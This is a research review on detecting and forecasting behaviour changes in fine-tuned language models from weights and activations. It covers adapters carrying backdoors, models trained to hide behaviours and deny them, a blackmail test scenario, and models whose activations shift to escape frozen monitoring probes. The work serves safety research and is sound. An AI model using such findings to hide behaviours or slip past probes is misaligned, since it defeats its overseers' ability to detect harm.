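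The method connects any two points closer than a distance ε, then gradually increases ε. As ε grows, clusters merge, and loops appear and fill in. For example, four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 form a loop when ε reaches 1. The loop disappears when ε reaches 1.41, the length of the diagonal, because all four points are then connected. A barcode lists the distances at which each cluster and loop appears and disappears. The researchers compared the barcodes of successive checkpoints to see how quickly the shape was changing.

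Researchers fine-tuned four models with LoRA on helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and data, the change in the loops was significantly concentrated in the first third of training. Yet three of the models (TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B and Mistral-7B) refused only about 2–3% of harmful prompts throughout. Phi-3-mini, the only model that had already had instruction training, reached refusal rates of 8% to 40%.

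The other three models' next-token probabilities shifted during training, so it would be wrong to conclude that their behavior did not change. In the three models where the researchers compared the timing, the shape of the activations changed fastest either at the same checkpoint as these probabilities did or one checkpoint (five steps) earlier. The refusal rate was also a coarse measure, based on 60 prompts and replies of at most 64 tokens.

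The early reorganization would not be much use as a safety alarm, because it can show that fine-tuning is changing a model but not whether the model is becoming safer. In the three models with repeated runs, it looked statistically the same whether the training data were helpful, harmless or mixed.

A signal tied to a particular behavior is easier to interpret. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data and tracked an SAE feature that responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. The feature became substantially more active when 5% of the code or health advice was bad, while measured misalignment was 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The models with 5% bad data had finished training and still passed the test, so the feature was not warning of misalignment that appeared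 later in the same training run. An alarm on such a model would be false unless the model misbehaves in ways the test did not cover.

In at least one case, a model that passed its tests misbehaved under other conditions. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) used Nghiem and colleagues' code on models trained with different proportions of harmful medical advice. In Llama 3.1 8B, the internal readings and the behavior changed together. In Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, the internal readings changed steadily as the proportion of harmful advice rose, but the answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until the data were 90% harmful. When Kaplan turned the reasoning off, the same models' answers also worsened steadily as the proportion rose.

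This also affects calibration. A regression fitted only to labels collected with reasoning turned on would associate this drift with mostly harmless behavior, and could then underestimate the risk when reasoning is turned off.

Drift and behavior may change at different rates. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on ordinary instructions and measured how far its weights drifted toward those of a harmfully trained model. Most of this drift came early, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. A forecast that assumed a constant loss of safety per unit of drift would have overestimated the loss early in training and underestimated it later.

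Behavior can also change while a relevant internal signal does not. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on math problems. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but probes for errors in its reasoning stayed about equally accurate. Another probe could distinguish early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer token, with an AUROC of 0.93, but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps, so a monitor that read only those steps would have missed the change.

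## What can weight changes and activation differences reveal about a finished fine-tune?

Someone who downloads an adapter from a public hub can't monitor its training and usually has only the adapter's weights and the original model. They can examine the weight change, or run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and compare their activations. Either method may show what the fine-tune was about, but predicting how often the fine-tuned model will misbehave is harder.

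### Taking a weight change apart

Comparing LoRA adapters by their stored matrices, B and A, can be misleading, because doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the weight change ΔW = BA the same. Two identical updates can therefore look different. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, avoid this problem with the singular value decomposition, which depends only on ΔW:

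ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each term takes the input's component along a direction v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and adds the result to the output along a direction u. The terms are ordered from the largest σ to the smallest. For example, an update that turns the input (1, 0) into (0, 3) and the input (0, 1) into (1, 0) has singular values of 3 and 1. Its overall size, called the Frobenius norm, is √(3² + 1²) = 3.16, and the first term accounts for 90% of the squared norm.

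A concentrated weight update can be a sign of a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger, such as outputting "HACKED" whenever a prompt contains "cf". *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) compares poisoned and benign adapters for three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The poisoned adapters had more concentrated singular values, and a detector separated the two groups perfectly, though it does not identify what a backdoor does.

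The directions may be more informative about behavior. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) treats the top singular vectors of the weight change as directions for newly learned behaviors. It measures the cosine similarity between these vectors and the fine-tuned model's activations as the model runs. This can flag an input that engages the new behavior, but it doesn't predict how often such inputs will occur.

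### Can the weights identify a harmful objective?

Paul used the decomposition to ask what an adapter had learned and whether it would be harmful. He made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Some were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two replies, but with the preferences reversed so that the model learned to prefer the worse one. Paul then gave the edited models 330 harmful requests, and a small safety classifier judged the replies. The table leaves out four adapters from a pilot study and four built from steering vectors for sycophancy.

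| How Paul made the adapters | Number | Replies judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on good replies ("healthy") | 10 | 11.2% |
| DPO with harmlessness preferences reversed | 8 | 26.6% |
| DPO with helpfulness preferences reversed | 6 | 15.3% |
| Steering vectors against refusal, written into the weights | 6 | 99.4% (incoherent text) |

A logistic regression on the size, concentration and directions of the updates separated every pair of these groups with an AUROC of 1.00. The hardest comparison was between the two kinds of DPO adapter, which differed only in their preference data. But the test sets had only two to five adapters per group, and the DPO comparison had five in total. If three were of one kind and two of the other, a random score would separate them perfectly one time in ten.

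All the DPO adapters also used the same random seed, and those with the same objective differed mainly in the number of training steps, so the training set probably contained adapters very similar to each test adapter. The healthy adapters came from ordinary fine-tuning rather than DPO, so the classifier that separated them from the harmful ones may have learned to recognize DPO instead of harm.

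Across the 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the classifier's score had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance. This is limited evidence that the score can predict how harmful an adapter will be, because the healthy adapters all scored near 0.001 and the DPO adapters near 0.999, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between the two groups. The adapters with reversed helpfulness were only slightly more harmful than the healthy ones, but they scored as high as those with reversed harmlessness.

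The size of the weight change was more informative when the training objective was known. Among the adapters with reversed harmlessness, ranking by Frobenius norm almost perfectly matched ranking by harmful compliance (a correlation of about 0.99), probably because both increased with the number of training steps. Size alone would be a poor warning sign, however, because in the pilot study the norm after 600 steps was within 4% of the average for healthy adapters, even though behavior differed most at that point. Paul suggests first identifying the type of training and then using size to estimate its severity, which would require labeled adapters of each type.

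The classifier failed completely on steering-derived adapters, which Paul built by writing differences in activations directly into the LoRA matrices without any training. It ranked every one of them as healthier than every DPO adapter, for an AUROC of 0.00. But at every strength, the steering-derived adapters made the models produce repeated tokens instead of sentences, so this result doesn't show that steering and DPO generally change weights in opposite ways. The safety classifier labeled nearly all of this text unsafe, while GPT-4o judged none of 300 replies harmful. Including the six adapters aimed at refusal would have raised the correlation with harmful compliance from 0.72 to 0.84, purely because the safety classifier mislabeled their output.

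Han and colleagues come closer to forecasting a rate. They trained 10,000 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B on the same set of multiple-choice science questions, varying settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. Given only the decomposed weights, a network predicted each adapter's accuracy with a Spearman correlation of 0.95 and an average error of 0.32 percentage points. The network learned from about 8,000 labeled adapters, all from this one task. It may mainly have learned to recognize good and bad training settings.

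The same approach was poor at identifying what an adapter had been trained on. When Han and colleagues trained each adapter on a single short text, the network predicted which emotions the text expressed only slightly better than chance (an AUROC of 0.61). The weights can therefore reveal how well an adapter performs without revealing much about its subject, at least when each adapter is trained on so little data.

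### Reading the subject from unrelated text

Activation differences are better at revealing the subject of a narrow fine-tune. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts. For each of the first five token positions, they calculate the average difference at the middle layer:

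δ_j = average of (fine-tuned activation at token j − original activation at token j)

The texts have nothing to do with the fine-tuning data, so one might expect δ to contain little of interest. In fact, it often points toward the subject of the training. The researchers interpret it in four ways, which differ in how much text they sample:

- The logit lens shows which tokens δ favors. This requires no sampled text.
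- Patchscope inserts δ into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, then reads the probabilities for the next token. The reading itself requires no sampled text, though another language model helps to choose the strength.
- Steering adds δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated questions. This samples full replies.
- An AI agent examines all these results and describes the fine-tune. In one version, it can also send five prompts to both models.

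For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the top Patchscope tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the model was steered and asked for a joke, it gave advice about high-growth stocks.

The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts or harmful advice, some had learned to hide a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The agent identified the general subject or purpose of 91% of the fine-tunes with five extra prompts, and 82% with none. An agent that had no activation differences but could send 50 prompts identified 39%. Even without extra prompts, the first agent saw steered and unsteered replies, so the 82% figure depends partly on sampled text and does not measure what the activations reveal on their own.

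A correct description also doesn't predict behavior. The agent's grade depended on whether it named the subject and purpose of the training, not on whether it predicted how often a behavior would occur. The same description would be correct for Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA and full fine-tunes on the same insecure code, even though one gave misaligned answers about ten times as often as the other.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by always making text about baking more likely. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the original model's. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested, and the loss on ordinary text fell in two of them, as expected if the trace helped only with the narrow data.

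This explanation implies that more varied training should leave a weaker trace, and it did. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly reduced the traces. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade was above 2 out of 5. Mixing in other text sometimes also weakened the false beliefs the researchers were trying to teach, but usually much less than it weakened the trace. Broad chat training left little or no trace. A trace is therefore good evidence about what a model learned, but a model without one may still have changed in important ways.

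### Turning activation differences into sentences

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of networks to write a description of an activation, whereas the logit lens can produce only a list of tokens. The first network turns the activation into text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the text has to contain information about the activation.

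These networks were trained on single activations, so it was unclear whether they could describe the difference between two. The researchers first tested them on word analogies. For example, the description of the activation for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", should mention "queen". Across four models, the descriptions included the expected word 80% to 87% of the time when the activations came from the words themselves, and they almost never included the subtracted word.

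The main test used 20 fine-tunes of each model, each trained to hide a different secret word. Given the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations on neutral prompts, the networks recovered most of the secret words. The best tokens to read them from usually came before the user's prompt, so the method could find a word before the fine-tuned model had received a question or written a token. The verbalizing network's text describes an activation and is not a sample of the fine-tuned model's behavior.

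The descriptions often mentioned "book" whatever the secret word was, which makes some successes less impressive. Further training on activation differences gave clearer evidence. On seven fine-tunes not used to train or tune the Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer, mentions of the correct word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of other models' secret words mostly stayed below 2%. The gain for Gemma-3-12B was much smaller, from 5.9% to 10.0%.

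The method was less useful for emergent misalignment. On three Qwen fine-tunes, an agent received an average grade of 2.67 out of 5 using these descriptions, 3.55 using Minder and colleagues' method, and 1.80 when it could only send prompts. The descriptions tended to begin with the style of a text, such as a blog article, and mention the harmful subject only in passing. Even a perfect description would not show how often the model behaves in a misaligned way.

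### Asking the fine-tuned model about itself

Another approach is to train a model to describe its own changes. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding a second LoRA adapter to the fine-tuned model, then asking the model how it has changed. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave several hundred copies of the model known behaviors, such as playing down fire risks, and trained one adapter to make all of them report these behaviors. This method samples text, but the text is a report of the behavior rather than an example of it.

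The researchers tested the adapter on 56 models with hidden behaviors, all of which had learned not to admit to them. An investigating agent with the adapter identified the behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. When questioned directly with the adapter applied, 50 of the 56 models correctly described their behavior at least once. The adapter also made models report behaviors they didn't have, usually ones from its own training set, so a single report is weak evidence that a model has the behavior.

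The adapter learns to report what a model was trained to do, which may differ from what the model does. Some of the training models never showed their assigned behavior when tested, but Shenoy and colleagues kept them in the data with that behavior as the correct answer. Removing these models did not clearly change the results. The share of replies that report a behavior is therefore not an estimate of how often the behavior occurs.

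*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez et al., 2026) comes closer to a forecast because its correct answers come from measured behavior. The team downloaded 213 public adapters for Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, many made for purposes unrelated to safety. They gave the original and fine-tuned models 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. A judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. A category's safety shift was the change in its average score from the original model to the fine-tuned one.

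The researchers trained models to report whether they had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same in a category. They compared a standard introspection adapter with a new design that processes the original model's output and the fine-tune's contribution separately. The table also includes a probe of the same models' activations. It shows the percentage of shifts for which each method gave the right direction, on fine-tunes by uploaders absent from the training data.

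| Test | Always the most common answer | Probe | Standard adapter | New adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, familiar categories | 64.6 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| Gemma, familiar categories | 53.7 | 50.9 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen, new categories | 48.4 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| Gemma, new categories | 51.0 | 47.1 | 43.6 | 51.9 |

The new adapter did best in every row, but it beat always giving the most common answer by only about 7 to 8 percentage points in the first three rows and by less than 1 in the last. Its macro-F1 in the last row was lower than the probe's (26.3 against 33.1), which suggests that it often gave the most common answer. The test set was also small, roughly a tenth of the 213 fine-tunes.

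The adapter's output can also indicate whether a shift is slight or substantial, but this is much less informative than a rate. A model could become "slightly riskier" by giving somewhat worse answers to many requests or very harmful answers to a few. Even this required measuring the behavior of all 213 fine-tunes across about 324,000 replies. Yoshida and colleagues present self-reports as a low-effort first check before full safety tests, which seems reasonable for fine-tunes similar to those in the training data.

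### Two blind spots

A method can also miss part of what changed because of the features or models it compares. Researchers often examine a fine-tuned model with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original one, whose features may not cover what the adapter adds. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B with four adapters trained on ordinary instructions. The study took the difference d between the adapted and original activations, and measured how well an autoencoder could rebuild it:

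relative error = ‖d − rebuilt d‖ / ‖d‖

The original model's autoencoders had errors of 1.13 to 2.46 across all six layers tested, worse than the error of 1 that an autoencoder would have if it always returned zero. Autoencoders trained on the differences themselves had errors of 0.34 to 0.65.

This shows that the original autoencoders can't process such differences, but they may still represent the relevant concepts. They were built for full activations, which share a large common component that cancels out in a difference. A fairer test would run the autoencoder on each model's full activations and compare the features. Fixed features can reveal an important change, as the feature for morally questionable characters did in GPT-4o.

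Prasanth K also compared the directions of the two sets of features. A typical adapter feature had a cosine similarity of about 0.07 with the closest of the 16,384 original features, which is roughly what a random direction would have. The adapter may have added something unrelated to the original features, or many of the new autoencoder's features may have learned nothing from its 2,000 training texts.

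Looking only at the fine-tuned model can also hide what the training suppressed. Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice, which made it less likely to recommend urgent care to users who needed it. They then trained one autoencoder on activations from both models and listed the 20 features that had changed most. Eight had become less active, including one for acute injuries, burns and toxic exposures. None of the eight was among the 20 most active features in the fine-tuned model, so someone who examined only that model would have missed them.

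Comparing the two models reveals such losses, but it also picks up harmless changes that any medical fine-tune might cause. To separate the two, the researchers trained a third model on correct medical advice with the same settings. Its rate of urgent-care recommendations did not change significantly, so the drop in the first fine-tune was probably due to the bad advice. Restoring the original model's activations at one late layer raised the first fine-tune's rate by 11.8 percentage points, which is good evidence that the change at that layer contributed to the drop. The list of suppressed features did not predict the size of the drop, so the researchers had to measure it from sampled replies.

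## Why do internal signals and behavior come apart?

Accurate probes at Gemma's early layers did not show where steering would work. In several models, fine-tuning reorganized the activations but barely changed refusal rates. These mismatches have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix another. For instance, retraining a probe can help if fine-tuning has shifted the activations, but not if the model never used the information the probe reads.

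### Readable but unused information

A successful probe shows that an activation contains information, but not that the later layers use it. Suppose activations have two coordinates, (x, y), and the later layers make the model refuse whenever y is positive, regardless of x. Two harmful requests have the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two harmless ones have (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A probe that labels a request harmful when x is positive classifies all four correctly, and the difference between the harmful and harmless means, (2, 0), also points along x.

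Subtracting (2, 0) from (1, 1) gives (−1, 1). The probe now labels the request harmless, but the model still refuses because y remains 1. Pushing along the probe's direction never changes any answer, however strong the push is. A push along y can change the answer, although y alone gives no information about whether a request is harmful.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, looked for a gap between internal signals and behavior in Pythia-1.4B. Each prompt assigned a one-word task to each of six items, added distracting text, and asked for the task of one item. The fully trained model answered 272 of 400 prompts incorrectly, but a probe identified the right task in 225 of those cases.

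A probe can find the right answer in the activations when the model answers wrongly, even if no information was lost on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Suppose the right answer is either A or B, and the model always gives A a score of 0. It gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The model always answers A, so it is wrong whenever B is right. A probe could get all of these cases right, but so could a decoder that reads the output scores.

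One test in Pythia compared a decoder trained on the final activation with another trained on the output scores, to check whether the scores had lost information. On 193 errors, the two decoders did about equally well, so there was no sign of a loss. But the test was weak, because the decoders found the right task in only 14% and 18% of these cases.

Intervening on the activation gives more direct evidence. Pushing it away from the model's answer and toward the probe's answer corrected 174 of 271 errors, while pushing it in a random direction corrected 21. The later layers can therefore respond to the probe's direction, but this does not show that the unedited model relies on it.

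Two probes that fit almost equally well can also give directions that affect behavior very differently. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, trained probes for several traits of a Qwen model acting as an agent. The probes for eagerness to use tools and willingness to take risks read the same layer and had R² values of 0.792 and 0.795, respectively. Steering with the tool-use direction raised the average number of tool calls per task from 1.3 to 4.3, while steering with the risk direction produced no clear increase in independent action.

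Steering with the risk direction affected the model's behavior, though not in the way the direction's label suggested. The model asked users for help much less often, and many more tasks ended without any tool call. Yap's description of the direction as "causally inert" is therefore too strong.

The usual remedy is a causal test. Steering along a direction shows whether it can change the behavior, and removing it shows whether the model depends on it. Neither test is conclusive alone, because steering strongly in almost any direction may disrupt a model, and self-repair can hide the effect of a removal. Both tests also require running an edited model, so they save less compute than a prediction from internal signals alone.

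### Reading the situation instead of the action

Yap's probes learned to distinguish prompts written to encourage a trait from prompts written to suppress it. Such a probe may detect what a prompt is about without predicting what the model will do.

A probe that recognizes only the subject of a reply can appear to predict a model's behavior. Suppose a model continues 90% of unsafe replies about hacking and 10% of those about medicine, and a test contains equal numbers of both. The probe will be correct 90% of the time if it predicts that the model will continue every hacking reply and no medical ones. But it can't distinguish the hacking replies the model will continue from those it won't, and it may fail completely on a third subject.

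*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, ICML 2026) reports three negative results of this kind.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one direction perfectly separated a fine-tuned model's activations from the original's. Yet the reading along that direction never crossed the alarm threshold in 143 contexts examined just before the assistant's turn, or in 342 cases where the model then continued an unsafe reply. A signal can therefore reliably detect that someone has edited a model but fail to predict a harmful reply.

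In Llama-3.1-8B, probes read the last token of an unsafe partial reply. They identified the subject almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, but the best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached only 0.801. Its accuracy was just 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject and tested on another did no better than this baseline for five of the six combinations.

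In Gemma-3-27B, directions for emotions gave readings that made sense as descriptions of a scenario where the model could use a tool to commit blackmail. But two versions of the scenario with the same opening had indistinguishable activations until the text first differed, because a transformer's activation at a token depends only on the text up to that token. If later input determines whether the model commits blackmail, no earlier reading can predict it. The effects of steering with the emotion directions also looked less specific when compared with the effects of steering with unrelated directions, such as those for cats and weather.

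These results are less of a problem for forecasts of an edit's average effect, which don't have to predict individual actions. But they show that a good test of a monitor should include situations absent from the training data and cases where the model acts differently in the same situation.

### When context changes what a direction means

A direction may track a concept well in the prompts used to build it and poorly elsewhere. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They summarized its performance with a margin:

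margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

If the factual answer scores 2 and the non-factual one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it adds −3, so a negative margin means the probe mostly scores non-factual answers higher than factual ones.

Telling the model it was "opposite day" and giving it a few examples made the probe's margin negative. The probe might have been tracking the expected answer instead of the factual one, so the researchers trained a new probe that also worked on opposite-day prompts. They then replayed conversations in which the model discusses its own consciousness or describes itself as a god. The new probe still worked on general questions, such as basic science, but its margin became negative on questions about the subject of the conversation. Steering along a direction also had very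 different effects at different points in a conversation.

One explanation is that the direction represents what is true for the character the model is playing. If so, a monitor that checks whether a reply is on the "factual" side would mark false replies as factual when they are true for that character.

The directions for traits can change too. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* rebuilds trait directions, such as one for assertiveness, under prompts that give the model different personas. The directions differed between personas, and these differences corresponded to changes in how well probes worked and what steering did. This matters especially for emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning may itself change the persona.

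In other cases, a model's statements change much more than its internal signals. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. The model asserted that light travels through the "luminiferous aether", as many people believed in Darwin's time. But a probe for truth rated such claims only slightly closer to true than before fine-tuning, and the model usually backed down when challenged.

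In models with emergent misalignment, by contrast, the probe rated many of the models' false claims as closer to true, and the models defended misaligned claims about half the time. The probe was therefore better at predicting how firmly a model would defend a claim than whether it would make the claim. Even for firmness it was not fully reliable, since its reading changed little for some kinds of misaligned claims although the models' behavior changed strongly.

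Recalibrating a probe in the new context can help, but the effort required depends on what has changed. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain text and applied it to chats. It still ranked true statements above false ones, but its scores had shifted, so they compared differences between scores instead of using a fixed cutoff. A new cutoff can correct a uniform shift, but not the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found, because those affected only some questions. Their opposite-day experiment also shows that a probe trained on one unusual context won't necessarily work in another.

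### When a signal becomes a training target

Training can also break the link between a signal and behavior. Song and colleagues' score for hidden knowledge, for example, stopped being a good predictor of relearning when they trained models to lower it. He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, studied a similar problem with a score for in-context learning, which is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. The score measures how much a model's attention changes when the examples have shuffled labels instead of correct ones:

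score = average of ‖a_correct − a_shuffled‖

Each *a* lists how an attention head divides its attention among the tokens, with shares that add up to 1. If a head puts all its attention on one token when the labels are correct and on a different token when they are shuffled, the lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The distance between them is √2, or about 1.414, the largest possible.

He and Hu fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to increase this score, which rose from 0.516 to 1.413. But on a question-answering test, the model was no more accurate with correct examples than with shuffled ones. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, fell from 37% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The share of heads that attended most to a label fell from 58% to 26%, as attention moved to punctuation, formatting and other parts of the examples.

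This is good evidence that a model can score higher without using examples better, but weaker evidence that training on the score destroyed in-context learning. Three models trained without the score also gained only 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points from correct examples on the same question-answering test. On a simpler test with arbitrary labels, the model trained on the score gained 35 points, while the other three gained 19 to 30.

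Probe-guided fine-tuning uses a probe's reading as the training signal to try to change the model's behavior. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares probes frozen during training with probes updated after every training step. The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B, which had little safety training, and a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal direction.

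With frozen probes, the training loss fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had changed in a way that kept the frozen probes from flagging harmful replies. With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially. In an experiment with Qwen3-14B, training against updated dishonesty probes raised an honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe design.

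The properties also remained detectable. The researchers trained new linear probes on the models before and after fine-tuning and measured the probes' AUROC on held-out examples.

| Model and property | Before | After training with updated probes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.85–0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |

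New probes worked about as well on the models trained with frozen probes. A developer who kept using the old probe would therefore be misled, but could still detect harmful text by training a new one. Updating the probes didn't require new labels, because the researchers reused the original labeled texts and only recomputed the activations.

These results come from LoRA adapters that the researchers trained mildly, for only 30 to 50 steps and with a penalty for changing the models' ordinary replies. They leave open whether the properties would stay detectable under stronger optimization. A high AUROC means that a probe can recognize harmful text, but it doesn't measure how often the model will write it.

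Lower harmfulness did not always mean better replies. The models trained with updated harmfulness probes almost never refused explicitly. They often reinterpreted the request as something harmless, and many of their replies were garbled, especially Mistral's. The honesty training did not have this problem.

Other studies support the main pattern. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) found that models with about 1 billion parameters partly evaded frozen probes, but retrained probes again detected toxicity accurately. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports the same contrast, though its setup is too similar to add much independent evidence.

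### Effects that are not proportional to the edit

Even a signal with a stable meaning can give a bad forecast if the edit is large. Ong and colleagues' propagation forecast, for example, assumes that doubling the steering strength doubles the side effect. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains why this assumption fails even in a simple model where steering changes every token's score at a constant rate.

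If token z starts with a score of s_z and gains m_z for each unit of steering strength α, its probability is

p_z(α) = exp(s_z + αm_z) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

Since the probabilities must add up to 1, a token's probability rises only while its m_z is above the current probability-weighted average of m_z. In the invented example below, the three tokens start with scores of 4, 3 and 0.

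| Token | Score gained per unit | Strength 0 | Strength 2 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| table | 0 | 72% | 21% | 0.2% |
| happy | 1 | 27% | 58% | 12% |
| ecstatic | 2 | 1% | 21% | 88% |

Increasing the strength of steering toward joy first makes "happy" more likely, then less likely as probability shifts to "ecstatic". At strength 0, the probability of "happy" rises by about 19 percentage points per unit of strength. Extrapolating at that rate to strength 5 would predict an impossible probability of about 120%.

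The theory also predicts that the total probability of words for the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, while the loss on ordinary text grows with the square of the strength at first. For example, if a strength of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01, a strength of 0.2 raises it by about 0.04. The loss has no linear term because a perfectly trained model is already at its minimum, where the slope is zero, so a forecast based on that slope would predict no damage.

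The theory relies on strong simplifications, such as prompts that contain only one concept, but experiments on eleven language models mostly agreed with it. The main exceptions occurred when steering made punctuation the most likely next token and the text degenerated. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also found that trait expression rose and then fell as steering strength increased, while coherence declined throughout.

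A trial at one strength can suggest the wrong conclusion about a stronger edit. In Yap's experiment, the unsteered agent made no tool calls in 38% of tasks. Steering toward tool use raised that share to 58% at strength 2 but lowered it to 26% at strength 3. With only 50 tasks per setting, the exact figures are uncertain.

Context can change the whole curve. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered models toward or away from refusal, both in ordinary chat and as agents that use tools. A common way to compare the two settings is the ratio

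T = effect in the agent / effect in chat

Suppose weak steering changes refusals by 5 percentage points in chat and 30 in the agent, while strong steering changes them by 90 and 80. T, the change in the agent divided by the change in chat, is then 6 for weak steering and about 0.9 for strong steering. Whether the agent seems more or less sensitive than chat therefore depends on the steering strength. Pinto found this dependence in all five combinations of model and steering goal in the main analysis. For Qwen2.5-7B steered toward refusal, T ranged from about 10 to 0.8.

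Pinto recommends measuring the full curve in both settings and comparing the strengths that produce half of the maximum effect. For Qwen2.5-7B steered toward refusal, this strength was 33.0 in chat but 20.6 in the agent. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 4.8 in chat and 5.9 in the agent, although this difference was not significant in a stricter analysis. A developer who chose a strength in chat could therefore steer the Qwen agent too strongly and the Llama agent too weakly. Pinto also tried to predict the difference between the two settings, but the predictor failed on new cases, so measuring the agent's curve still requires running the agent.

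## Can an internal check replace behavioral tests in safety screening?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model may not know whether its uploader has weakened its safety training. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) introduces AMS, a scanner that checks the model's activations for signs of such changes. The scan takes less than a minute and doesn't require sampling any replies from the model.

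### How the scanner works

AMS uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts: harmful content, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests that the model should refuse. The two prompts in a pair are worded alike, but only one is a problem. For example, one asks how to hack into someone's bank account, and the other asks how to set up one's own.

The scanner records the activation at the last token of each prompt and builds a difference-of-means direction from the harmful and harmless prompts. It measures how many standard deviations apart the two groups are along that direction, which is essentially the discriminability index d′ that Braun used to predict steering. AMS tests the layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the network and keeps the one with the largest separation.

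The scanner has two tiers. Tier 1 compares the separation with fixed thresholds. A model passes if its lowest separation on the three concepts is above 3.5, gets a warning if it is between 2 and 3.5, and counts as critical if it is below 2. The idea is that safety training teaches a model to represent harmful and harmless requests differently, so a small separation suggests that this training is missing.

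Tier 2 compares the model with a trusted copy of the model it is supposed to be. The directions from the two models must have a cosine similarity above 0.8, and their separations must differ by less than 20%. The comparison can reveal an edit that rotates the direction without bringing the two groups of prompts closer together.

### The test on 14 models

Messenger scanned 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Seven were ordinary chat models, two were base models with no instruction training, and five were variants meant to refuse less. Messenger also gave each model 20 harmful requests and estimated how often it complied by searching its replies for refusal phrases.

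To test the thresholds fairly, Messenger recalculated them 14 times, each time leaving out one model and then classifying it. This gave the expected label for 10 of the 14 models (71%), compared with seven if every model had been labeled "pass".

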